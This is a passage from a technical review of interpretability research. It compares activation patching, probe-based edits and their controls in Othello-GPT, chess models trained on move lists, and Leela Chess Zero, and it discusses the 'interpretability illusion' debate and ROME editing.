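| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, same direction without the part that the name-finding heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

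Most of the learned MLP direction's effect comes from a part that cannot influence the output by itself. Such parts are easy to find in the MLP because a matrix maps its 3,072 hidden numbers to only 768 outputs, so changes within a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect those outputs. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream that has no effect on any later component. The main Othello edits change the residual stream, so this particular failure is less likely to explain their success.

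Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They use a toy network from the original paper that turns an input $x$ into $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output equals the input. Makelov and colleagues regard the third number as the true carrier of the signal, yet the third direction also fails their test. When the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, patching along this direction changes the output to 5. With the direction's disconnected part removed, the output is only 1.8, or 20% of the effect. A direction can therefore fail the test even when both groups accept it.

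They also question the experiments. In their view, a patch that changes 4.2% of answers identifies nothing relevant. The preference score can reach about 50% when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, which risks overfitting. On the name task, however, Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates, and they argue that three components, each with a 46.7% effect, would together be enough to change the answer.

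The reply weakens the test that removes the disconnected part, but the comparison with the whole MLP activation does not depend on that test. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turned this comparison into a general rule. If a vector is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching each part add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. The rule holds exactly in the two-dimensional example, where patching along the other diagonal changes the output by −1, and $1 + (-1) = 0$. The rule also implies that patching the rest of the MLP activation should have had an effect of about −55%, because $46.7 - 54.7 = -8$.

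Patching part of a vector can thus have a larger effect than patching the whole vector only if the rest of the vector has the opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that training causes much of this excess when it keeps rewarding larger effects. In fourteen language models, they trained distributed alignment search to match the effect of replacing the entire input, instead of making the effect as large as possible. At the last vector before the output, the learned effect had been far above that of replacing the input, and this change brought it close. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept has a larger effect than its whole vector, by 17 points, so an excess does not prove that a direction is meaningless, only that the size of its effect is poor evidence of its quality.

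Board probes carry less of this risk because researchers train them to label squares without using the predicted moves. But some of the risk returns when researchers choose an edit's strength by its results, as Nanda did for individual examples and Lee and colleagues did by searching ten strengths per square. Choosing the strength on some games and testing it on others would avoid this.

### Locating information and editing it

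An edit can work at one layer even if the network stores the information elsewhere. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether successful edits show where information is stored, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers. For each fact, they located the information by adding noise to the subject and restoring clean MLP activations a few layers at a time. Then they edited the fact with ROME, which makes a small change to the weights of one MLP, and recorded how much the probability of the false answer rose.

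The correlation between the location results and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location results raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last.

Inserting a false fact may be the wrong kind of edit to compare, so Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and two other variants, with four editing methods. The location results never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The researchers suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have accumulated: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." In their view, locating a fact and finding the best place to change it are different questions.

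Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is often nearly equivalent to intervening on one direction of the MLP's hidden activations. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the success score fell below 0.001. ROME may therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the MLP stores the fact.

The main location results rely on noise, which Zhang and Nanda found can disrupt a model's mechanisms. Hase and colleagues got similar results after replacing activations with zeros, but zeros are no more natural than noise. Location results based on matched real inputs might predict editing success better.

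Baldwin's substitutions in Othello-GPT showed a similar gap, working best one or two layers before the layer with the most accurate probe. A successful edit at layer 4 is good evidence that later layers can use a board written there, but weak evidence that the network stores the board at layer 4 rather than at layer 3 or 6.

### Controls for a stored board

Lee and colleagues made sure that their target boards had no disconnected groups of discs and that each edit changed the set of legal moves. These checks rule out absurd boards and edits that would have no detectable effect, but even with a sensible target board, the edited activation can still be very unlike any the model would produce itself. The following comparisons test the activation directly.

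| Control | Result that supports a stored board | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | Predictions do not move towards the target board | Predictions fit the target board about as well as after the real edit |
| Donor with the same board, reached by other moves | Predictions stay the same | Legal moves lose probability to illegal ones |
| Real donor beside a probe-built vector | Both produce the donor board's legal moves | Only one of them does |
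| Restoring the part the probe does not read | Predictions stay with the new board | Predictions return to the old board |

#### A random vector of equal length

A random-vector control shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the network at all. For a single-square edit, the researcher adds a random vector of the same length as the probe's direction, and for a whole-board substitution, a random vector replaces the entire activation. If the network still predicts the real game's moves after the substitution, the activations at earlier moves must have supplied the information.

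A random direction is a weak control, however. In 512 dimensions, its typical overlap with any given probe direction is only about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.04, so it barely changes any square. The direction for an unrelated square is a stricter control because it also carries board information. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* describes a similar control in a chess network, a placebo direction for a broader concept. The experiment patched a direction for pins, where a piece cannot move because it shields its king. The patch changed the network's evaluation of positions, but the placebo and a second control limited what the result could show about pins.

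Li, Nanda, Lee and their colleagues compared their Othello edits with the unedited network, not with random vectors. Researchers have compared edits with random vectors in a chess model trained on move lists.

#### The same board by another route

Different games can reach the same board. In the starting position that Li and colleagues use, Black holds D4 and E5 and White holds D5 and E4. From there, the moves C5, C6, D6 and the moves D6, C6, C5 both leave Black on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5 and White on C6 and E4, with White to move. If White then makes the same fourth move in both games, the latest move also matches, and the games differ only in the order of their first three moves.

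Two games can reach the same board through different move orders. If later layers use the last column's vector mainly for its board, copying that vector from one game into the other should leave the predictions unchanged. If the predictions get worse, the later layers also depend on traces of the move order, and some failures of probe-built vectors may come from missing history rather than a missing board. Unchanged predictions are weaker evidence, because both games have the same legal moves and the earlier columns still contain enough information to find them. The Othello edits by Li, Nanda, Lee, Hazineh, Baldwin and their colleagues all used calculated vectors, so none includes this test. The test is easiest early in a game, since long games rarely arrive at the same board.

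#### A real donor beside a built vector

The researcher picks two unrelated games of equal length and makes two substitutions at the same layer. One inserts the donor game's own vector, and the other inserts a vector built from the donor's board. If only the real vector works, the built one is missing something or is too unusual for the later layers to handle. If only the built vector works, the result is suspicious, and the first thing to check is that vector's norm.

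The comparison can also reveal hidden pathways. Grant and colleagues suggest checking which units a patch activates. In Othello-GPT, one could list the neurons in layers 6 and 7 that activate after each substitution. A neuron that activates for the built vector, but not for the real one or in the donor game, would be a warning sign of a hidden pathway, even if the model predicts the right moves.

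Hazineh and colleagues came closest to this control, since they scored their edits against a normal run that ended with the other move. In chess, Jenner and colleagues patched in activations from runs on other positions, but they did not test vectors built from probes alongside them.

#### Restoring what the probe does not read

A minimal edit, which keeps the part of the vector that the probe misses, can reveal a rival copy of the board there. With a real donor, the researcher can also split the difference between the two vectors into a part that the probe reads and a part that it misses, and patch each separately. Let $\Delta = x_{\text{don}} - x_{\text{rec}}$, and let $W$ be the probe's matrix:

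$$x_{\text{read}} = x_{\text{rec}} + W^{+}W\Delta, \qquad x_{\text{unread}} = x_{\text{rec}} + \big(I - W^{+}W\big)\Delta$$

The vector $x_{\text{read}}$ takes its board scores from the donor and everything else from the receiving game. These scores come from an actual activation vector, so the researcher does not have to invent them the way Baldwin did. The vector $x_{\text{unread}}$ keeps the receiving game's board scores and takes everything else from the donor.

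The two changes are at right angles, so the rule from Tanyel and Ayvaz applies. Suppose copying the whole donor vector has an effect of 0.9, on the scale where 1 means the donor's own output. If $x_{\text{read}}$ has an effect of 0.8, the unread part should contribute about 0.1, and the stored board accounts for most of the effect. If $x_{\text{read}}$ reaches 1.3, the unread part should contribute about −0.4, and the patch on the board directions would overstate their normal role. Two unrelated boards differ a lot, so the approximation may be poor, and it is safer to measure both effects than to infer one from the other.

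This control is most informative at layer 4 or 5, before the unread part fills with move predictions for the old board.

Different Othello studies have run the two halves of this control. Baldwin discarded the unread part, and Nanda, Lee and their colleagues kept it. Because the studies also used different networks, boards and numbers of edited layers, comparing their results cannot show how much the unread part contributes.

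## Edits and patches in a chess model trained on move lists

One group working on chess used two controls that the Othello edits lacked. It compared its edits with random vectors of equal length, and it measured how similar a network's activations are when different moves lead to the same board. It also tried a patch copied from a later moment of the same game.

### How chess differs from Othello

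A chess square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which gives thirteen possible states. A linear probe for the whole board therefore produces 64 × 13 = 832 scores, compared with 192 in Othello. Researchers have edited chess networks whose activation vectors contain only 512 or 768 numbers, so no vector can produce most sets of 832 scores exactly. Baldwin's method of calculating a vector from a complete board would give an approximation at best. The chess experiments instead change a few pieces or copy vectors from a real run.

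Moves also take several tokens. In UCI notation, a text format for chess programs, White's most common first move is e2e4, and many chess networks receive it as the two tokens e2 and e4. As Davis and Sukthankar explain in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, such a network has to run twice to make a move. It picks the start square in the first run, then that square is added to the input and it picks the destination in the second. If a pawn reaches the far side of the board, the move needs a third token for the piece the pawn becomes.

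The training games come from real players, who prefer good moves to random ones. A network that predicts human play therefore gives many legal moves almost no probability. The Othello error count doesn't work here because it is based on every legal move ranking near the top, so chess researchers check only whether the predicted moves are legal.

### Deleting one piece

Edits had worked poorly on an Othello network trained on human games, perhaps because the training set had too few games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used far more data, training an 8-layer and a 16-layer network on 16 million human chess games with one token per character of the move list. Karvonen then found the piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on its square, and sampled five moves. The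 table gives the percentage of sampled moves that were legal over 5,000 positions.

| Network | No edit, piece removed from the board | Edit, piece removed from the board | Edit, original board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0 | 90.4 | 81.8 |
| 16 layers | 40.5 | 92.0 | 85.4 |

The unedited networks score about 41% on the changed board because they usually select a move for the missing piece. The score could rise to about 90% even if the edit only prevented moves with that piece, because nearly all the network's other moves would still be legal.

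The last column helps to rule this out. Some moves become legal only when the piece is gone, such as a queen move to the square the piece occupied, and one would expect such moves from a network that treats the square as empty. In the 16-layer network, 92.0% of the moves were legal on the changed board and 85.4% on the original, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the changed board. The figure is at least 8.6% for the 8-layer network.

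However, the edits had side effects. When Karvonen deleted a pawn on c2, the probe's readings of the other pawns became less distinct. Choosing the best edit strength for each case raised the share of legal moves to about 98%. Karvonen treats this figure as an upper bound because the method uses the answer to choose the strength.

### Comparing vectors of equal length

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. They trained a 12-layer network on 94 million games from the website Lichess, using UCI tokens. Its recommended moves are legal 99.9% of the time, and most of the illegal moves come just after a pawn promotion, which is rare in the training data.

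Separate probes were trained for White's start squares, White's destinations, Black's start squares, Black's destinations and promotions. Except for promotions, each probe covers only one player's turns, so within a given probe "white" always means "mine" or always means "yours". This avoids the problem that made linear black/white probes fail in Othello.

In each test, they ran the network on part of a game and noted the square it preferred and the piece standing there. They then ran it again and added a vector $u$ to the activation $x$:

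$$x' = x + \eta\,\frac{\lVert \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert}\,u, \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

LayerNorm rescales the stream before each layer of a transformer uses it. The formula sets the length of every added vector to half that of the rescaled activation. Davis and colleagues compared a random vector, the negative of the probe's direction for the preferred piece, two vectors based on sparse autoencoders, and an activation from six tokens later.

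They scored the output $y$ by the total probability of tokens that could form part of a legal move on a board $B$:

$$P(y \mid B) = \sum_{v \in G_B} y_v$$

Here $G_B$ is the set of those tokens. The score equals one minus the probability of illegal tokens. Each output can have several scores, because $B$ can be the original board, the board without the deleted piece, or the board six tokens later.

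| Vector added | Board used for scoring | Average legal probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 99.7 |
| None | Piece removed | 41.0 |
| Probe direction | Piece removed | 88.8 |
| Autoencoder directions | Piece removed | Slightly above 41.0 |
| Activation from six tokens later | Original | 55.0 |
| Activation from six tokens later | Six tokens later | 62.0 |

The autoencoder results and the 41.0% baseline come from a separate set of 403,848 interventions, and the rest from a set of 498,058.

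#### Probe directions and random vectors

Random vectors left the network's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for probe edits of the same length. The effect of a probe edit therefore depends on its direction, not just its size. This control doesn't show that the direction is specific to one square, which would require a stricter comparison with another square's direction.

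The 88.8% is an average probability, although the paper's abstract reports it as a success rate of 88%. It is about 81% of the way from the 41.0% baseline to the unedited network's 99.7% on the real board. As with Karvonen's test, much of this gain could come from suppressing one piece.

A single worked example gives better evidence that an edit changed the board. After the moves e2e4 and d7d5, the network gives a 75.8% probability to moving the white pawn on e4, which can capture the black pawn on d5. Davis and colleagues added the black-pawn directions for d7 and e5 and subtracted those for d5 and e7. On the resulting board, the pawn on e4 can neither capture nor advance. The probability of moving it became negligible, even though the edit didn't add or subtract the direction for e4, and the probability of moving the pawn on d2 rose to 76%.

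The edited board is the position that normally follows e2e4 and e7e5. In human games, White usually moves the knight from g1 there, not the pawn from d2. The output is legal on the edited board but is not what people usually play, which suggests that the edit did not reproduce everything a real game would have put into the activation.

Some of the edits' failures may come from their strength. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, varied $\eta$ from 0 to 2 in what appears to be the same network. Edits worked only in a narrow range, whose centre at move $x$ was roughly

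$$H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^{-x}$$

This formula gives a strength of 0.56 at the first move, 0.39 at the second and about 0.3 from the fifth onwards. With a well-chosen strength, the legal probability reached 92%. By the same formula, the larger study's fixed strength of 0.5 was too high for most of its positions, even though its own tests had found that lower values did little. The studies may disagree because they edited different numbers of layers at once. Karvonen found that editing more layers requires less strength at each.

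The probes may also have been imperfectly suited to the test positions. Davis and colleagues trained them on activations from the last five tokens of each game, but made their edits between tokens 5 and 35, when most games are still in the opening or early middlegame.

#### Why the autoencoder edits failed

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned features, chosen here from 12,288. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept, such as a knight on f3, which would allow cleaner edits. Davis and colleagues obtained some edit vectors by training a probe on the features and translating its weights back into the residual stream, and others by taking the average difference in features between boards with and without a given piece.

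The abstract reports a 41% success rate for these edits, but the network scores 41.0% without them. The improvement was statistically significant only because the sample was so large. Given the sample size and the spread of the scores, the reported p-values correspond to gains of less than one percentage point.

The features also made the board harder to read. Probes trained on them classified 77% to 88% of squares correctly, depending on the layer, compared with 82% to 95% for probes trained directly on the activations. Davis and colleagues attribute the failure to training that rewards accurate reconstruction without regard to pieces and squares, so one feature may combine unrelated parts of the board. They think lost information is a less likely cause. But the autoencoders averaged only about 14 features per activation, while a chess game starts with 32 pieces, so one feature per piece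 was impossible in most of the tested positions. Because direct probe edits worked in the same network, the failure is evidence that these autoencoders are poor editing tools rather than that the network stores no board.

### A patch from six tokens later

For the patch, Davis and colleagues took an activation that the network had computed six tokens later in the same game. They added it at the same strength as the other vectors. Ordinary activation patching would have replaced the old activation. The two operations are

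$$x'_{\text{replace}} = x_{i+6}, \qquad x'_{\text{add}} = x_i + \gamma\,x_{i+6}$$

where $i$ is the position of the token and $\gamma$ is the multiplier from the formula above.

With addition, the whole original board stays in the vector. A linear probe with matrix $W$ and no constant term reads

$$Wx'_{\text{add}} = Wx_i + \gamma\,Wx_{i+6}$$

Suppose White's knight moves from g1 to f3 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Let a positive score mean that a square holds the knight and a negative score that it is empty. If g1 scores +6 before the move and −6 after it, adding $\gamma$ times the later score to the earlier one gives 6 − 3 = +3, so the probe's reading is still that the knight is on g1. If f3 goes from −6 to +6, the sum is −3, so f3 still reads as empty. The patch makes both readings less certain but doesn't change which square reads as holding the knight.

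Most of the added vector repeats information already in the activation. Three ordinary moves change at most six squares, so at least 58 of the 64 stay the same, and much of the patch's fixed length goes toward strengthening their labels. A probe edit of the same length concentrates on one piece. A milder version of true patching would add a fraction of the difference, $s\,(x_{i+6} - x_i)$, which does not strengthen unchanged information and becomes a full replacement at $s = 1$.

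#### Whose turn it is

Six tokens also change the player to move. Each move takes two tokens unless a pawn promotes, so six tokens are three moves, and an odd number of moves passes the turn to the other side. A common opening shows this:

| Tokens after the start marker | Moves played | Player to move |
|---|---|---|
| e2 e4 e7 e5 g1 f3 b8 c6 f1 b5 | 5 | Black |
| The same, then a7 a6 b5 a4 g8 f6 | 8 | White |

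If the network receives the first ten tokens, its own activation is used to predict a move for Black, while the patch adds an activation used to predict a move for White. In Othello, adding a direction for the other player was enough to shift most predictions to that player's moves. The chess patch probably carries a similar signal about whose turn it is, along with the new board and a different place in the sequence. A patch from eight tokens later would have kept the same player to move and the same stage of the move.

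Davis and colleagues interpret the scores of 55.0% and 62.0% as a sign that the patch disrupted the network's ability to find legal moves on either board. A mixture of predictions for the two boards would explain the scores about as well. If the output gave half its probability to good moves on the original board and half to good moves on the later one, it would score around 50% on each, even though every predicted move would be legal on at least one board. Adding a second activation to the first is likely to produce such a mixture. Measuring the probability of tokens that are legal on neither board would distinguish the two explanations.

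The scores add up to 117%, so at least 17% of the probability must have gone to tokens that counted as legal on both boards. This overlap should be rare when the next token is a start square, because one board needs a white piece on that square and the other a black one. The overlap must come mainly from destination squares, or from scoring the later board without regard to whose turn it was.

The result is therefore weak evidence about whether real activations can transfer a board state from one point in a game to another. Even a full replacement would have combined the later activation with earlier columns that lack the last three moves. Attention heads in later layers could then have restored the older board, as they do after early substitutions in Othello-GPT.

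### The best layers for reading and for editing

A preprint of the study by Davis and colleagues breaks down the results of the probe edits by layer, which the journal version does not. Edits to the initial embeddings or after layer 1 had very little effect. The effect began to appear at layer 2 and became substantial at layer 3. Edits worked best between layers 3 and 7, then became less successful. Probe accuracy rose from 82% at layer 1 to 90% at layer 3, peaked at 95% around layers 7 and 8, and was still 94% at layer 12.

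These results are hard to reconcile with the overall averages. If many of the 498,058 interventions had been edits to the embeddings or layer 1, the network's top choice would have stayed the same in far more than 0.05% of cases. The averages probably come from edits to the more effective layers or to several layers at once.

Karvonen's edits to single layers of the 8-layer network follow a similar curve:

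| Layer edited | Legal moves on the changed board (%) | Difference from no edit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0 | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 | +1.5 |

Editing layer 5 alone scores within 5 points of the best edit to several layers. Editing layer 8 alone has almost no effect, scoring 42.5% compared with 41.0% without an edit. Edits to layers 1 and 2 score well below that baseline, so they damaged the predictions. Karvonen used stronger edits when changing only one layer, which may be why edits to early layers did harm here but had little effect in the study by Davis and colleagues.

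Davis and colleagues propose that early edits fail because the network has not yet encoded the board, and late edits fail because it has already used that encoding. Later heads may also undo early edits by copying information from earlier columns. *Decoding Chess Mastery* reports that 20 heads in an older 12-layer chess network attend to one player's previous moves. Regular attention patterns of this kind are common in that network's first seven layers. Removing the piece from every column at layer 1 would help separate the two explanations for why early edits fail. If the edit still failed, copying from earlier columns could not be the cause.

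The decline after layer 7 may also have a technical cause. The residual stream vector usually gets longer as layers add to it, but its rescaled version stays about the same length. An edit set in proportion to the rescaled length would therefore make up a smaller share of the activations in later layers. Tuning the edit strength separately for each layer would show how much of the decline remains.

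Other evidence does suggest that the board representation no longer influences the predicted move by the last layer. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks with 12 layers each and put probes on the final activations. For each network, they compared the change to the activation that would most improve the probe's board with the change that would most improve the predicted move. The average cosine similarity between the two was at most 0.034, which is about as much as two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap.

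Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes extract play no causal role in most of the networks. Their comparison covers only the final activation, after which no layer remains to turn a board into moves, so it is compatible with edits that work at layers 3 to 7. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* also reports that reading and patching peak at different layers in both sizes of its chess network, but it studies pins rather than whole boards.

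### The same board by different moves

White can play d2d4 and then c2c4, or c2c4 and then d2d4. If Black plays g8f6 in between, both games have the same pieces on the same squares. A network that stored only the board should have nearly the same activation after either game.

Davis and colleagues took 200,000 move sequences and grouped those that ended with the same arrangement of pieces, keeping groups of at least ten. At each layer, they compared the cosine similarity of activations within a group with that of activations in general. They expressed the difference as Cohen's $d$:

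$$d = \frac{\bar{C}_{\text{same board}} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{C}_{\text{same board}}$ is the average similarity within groups, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation for random pairs. The spread in the table comes from dividing the extra similarity by $d$.

| Layer | Extra similarity within groups | Spread among random pairs | Effect size $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
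| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 7.6 |

The difference was statistically significant at every layer. The activations of equal boards become more alike with depth, but more slowly than the effect size, $d$, suggests. Between layers 3 and 8, $d$ grows about sixfold, while the extra similarity only doubles. The rest of the growth in $d$ comes from the spread among random pairs, which falls to a third of its layer 3 value.

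#### Shared moves and game length

Davis and colleagues conclude that the network's activations respect the Markov property of chess, meaning that they depend on the current board and not on the moves that led to it. The comparison cannot establish this, because games that reach the same board often contain the same moves in a different order, as in the example above, and so have the same length and the same player to move. Random pairs of games usually differ in all three respects.

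The embedding row has an effect size of 0.5, even though the vector cannot contain a computed board before layer 1. At that point the vector depends only on the last token and its position in the sequence, so the effect must come from groups that share last tokens or similar lengths more often than random pairs do. In later layers, attention also brings in the earlier moves, so two games with the same moves could have similar vectors even if the network never computed where the pieces stand.

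Balogh and Jelasity found some evidence that game length affects chess networks. Many of their networks suddenly became very unreliable once games passed 150 moves, the limit in the training data. They interpret this as a sign that the networks do not store boards independently of length. But the networks never trained on positions that late in a sequence, so their failure there is weak evidence about the effect of length in games within the limit.

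A fairer comparison would match pairs on these factors. Each pair of games with equal boards could be compared with a pair that has the same length, the same last move and almost the same list of moves, but whose boards differ by one piece. If the activations for equal boards were still clearly more similar, shared moves and length could not explain the difference. This outcome is plausible because the effect grows through the middle layers, where probes also decode the board best.

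Two games can reach the same arrangement of pieces but differ in which moves are allowed. For example, a king that has moved and returned to its square can no longer castle. A good network should therefore represent some games differently even when their boards look identical.

#### Similar and interchangeable activations

Even a high similarity would not show that one activation can stand in for another. The edits in the same study make this clear. Adding a vector half as long as the activation, at right angles to it, leaves a cosine similarity of

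$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.89$$

The random vectors and the probe directions were both half as long as the rescaled activation. If the raw activation was about as long as its rescaled version and the probe directions were roughly at right angles to it, both edits produced activations with a cosine similarity of about 0.89 to the original. Edits with random vectors left the model's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, while edits with probe directions almost always changed it. Cosine similarity weights all directions equally, but later layers respond to particular directions.

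Davis and colleagues also infer that one edit should work for the same board at different times in a game. They could test this by calculating an edit from one move order and applying it to another that reaches the same board. Swapping activations between the two games, as in the control proposed for Othello, would test the activations themselves. Networks trained on human games suit this test better than Othello-GPT in one respect, because their predictions include preferences among the legal moves. The swap could therefore reveal a loss of information even if every predicted move stayed legal.

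## Patching square by square in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, gives its network the board directly, whereas networks trained on move lists have to work out where the pieces stand before choosing a move. The network then gives each legal move a probability. In normal play, the engine combines the network with a search through possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search, so that any calculation about future moves had to happen inside a single run. A slightly smaller version of the network has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess without search.

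### One vector for each square

The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and about 109 million parameters. Its input sequence has one position for each of the board's 64 squares. Each square's vector initially encodes the piece on that square, general facts such as castling rights, and the squares that a piece could reach from there in one move. The input labels pieces as the player's or the opponent's and always shows the board from the player's side, so Leela is given the relative labels that Othello-GPT had to learn.

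Leela has a separate vector for each square, so a researcher can overwrite the one for h4 at one layer without changing the other 63. The replacement can come from a run on another chess position, so the researcher doesn't have to construct it. In Othello-GPT, one vector in the last column represents all 64 squares, and a researcher needs a probe to find the direction for the square they want to change.

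The vector for h4 can contain much more than the piece on h4. Attention runs between all pairs of squares in both directions, so information from anywhere on the board can reach h4 in the first layer. Still, Jenner and colleagues found that information about a move usually sits on the squares involved in it. The network's output favours this arrangement, because the logit for moving a piece from square $a$ to square $b$ depends only on the final vectors of those two squares:

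$$\text{logit}(a \to b) = f\big(x_a^{15}\big) \cdot g\big(x_b^{15}\big)$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are small networks that treat every square alike. (Pawn promotions need some extra steps.)

Patching Leela can show where the network stores or sends what it computes about the board, such as whether a rook arriving on h4 would give checkmate. Because Leela receives the board as input, patching it can't show how a network reconstructs a board from moves.

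### Choosing the changed positions

Each donor position differs from its original in one small detail that changes the best move. Jenner and colleagues report in a post about the project that they first made these changes by hand and then used a weaker network to automate the choice.

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and an annotated best line. They count each player's turn as a move, so the third move in a line is the first player's second. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

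- A much smaller chess network, with 390,000 parameters, gave no more than 10% probability to any of the first player's moves in the line.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The smaller network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the line was predictable.

This left about 22,500 puzzles. For each one, the researchers generated a few hundred changed positions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They then narrowed these down:

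1. Discard illegal positions.
2. Keep a change only if Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10%.
3. Discard it if the smaller network's log odds for that move fall by more than 0.2.
4. Discard it if Leela rates the new position as clearly better for the player, since the old move may then have lost only to an even stronger one.
5. Of the changes that remain, pick the one that alters the smaller network's move probabilities least.

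The log odds of a move with probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Step 3 removes obvious disruptions, such as an enemy pawn that attacks the square where the first piece lands. The remaining disruptions should affect only calculations that Leela performs and the smaller network doesn't.

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate along the edge of the board. The changed square is h6, which lies between h4 and the king. A piece there blocks the check, so the knight sacrifice no longer works, even though the knight's own move is unchanged.

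The original network also takes in earlier positions from the game, and a changed position has no such history. Jenner and colleagues so trained the network further until it gave the same output with or without a history, and it stayed as strong as before. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the patching on the same Leela network with its history inputs intact. They gave each changed position the original position's history, which makes the input slightly out of distribution because no legal move leads from that history to the changed position. They found the same pattern when they filled the history with copies of the current position and when they used the version of the network that ignores history.

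### From the changed square to the first move

Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the original position, replaced one square's vector at one layer with the corresponding vector from the changed position, let the remaining layers run, and recorded how far the log odds of the correct move fell. Covering every square and layer takes 64 × 15 = 960 patched runs per puzzle.

In the example, the square with the largest effect changes from layer to layer. In early layers it is h6, the changed square. In the middle layers, h4, where the rook will land on the third move, becomes important. In late layers, g6, where the knight lands on the first move, has the largest effect. The averages over all the puzzles show the same pattern.

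The network's design explains the two ends of this path. Only the changed square differs between the two inputs, so every later difference has to start there. At the other end, the logit of the knight's move depends directly on the final vector for g6. But the design doesn't require the information to pass through h4.

Jenner and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 14, so the one they call layer 10 is layer 11 when counting from 1. Patching the third move's landing square there lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the changed square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. This averaged only 0.55, even though picking the largest of 61 effects favours the comparison. In probabilities, the two losses look like this:

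| Probability before the patch | After a loss of 1.88 | After a loss of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 37% |
| 90% | 58% | 84% |

For the first entry, log odds of 0 become −1.88, and $1/(1 + e^{1.88}) \approx 0.13$.

The selection rules limit how much of the total effect this one square can account for. Leela gives the correct move a probability of at least 50% in the original position and less than 10% in the changed one, so the log odds differ by at least 2.2. An average loss of 1.88 is therefore at most about 86% of the average difference, and probably a good deal less, because Leela often gives the correct move more than 50%. Some of the information must reach the output by other routes.

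The squares of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much calculation, or that weakening the opponent's best answer doesn't make the first move look worse. They also don't know why the squares that pieces leave matter so much less than the squares where they land.

These experiments can't show whether a patched network's predictions fit one consistent board. The output stage rules out illegal moves, so the network can't predict a move that is legal only on the changed board, and the researchers tracked the log odds of just one move. Cruz (2025) patched the same network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found some indirect evidence. At the last layer, the effect of the remaining squares rises, and the square responsible is usually where the network's preferred move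 in the changed position would land. A patch there seems to bring in the donor's choice of move, not just damage the original one.

### The attention head between the squares

If information moves from h4 to g6, an attention head must move it. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn, and the head they call L12H12, which is in layer 13 counting from 1, had by far the largest average effect. Its location fits the square-by-square results, in which the third move's landing square matters most around layers 11 and 12 and the first move's landing square matters most after layer 13.

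An attention head gives each square a weighted sum of information from all 64 squares. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that square $i$ gives to square $j$, and $W$ is the matrix that selects what the head copies, the output at square $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{64} A_{ij}\, W x_j$$

The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 such weights for each position. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight is the one with the first move's landing square as $i$ and the third move's landing square as $j$.

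Jenner and colleagues set this weight to zero. In the example, that removes only the term $A_{\text{g6},\text{h4}}\,W x_{\text{h4}}$ from the head's output at g6. The log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. General damage to the head is therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop, since removing the other weights disturbs the head far more.

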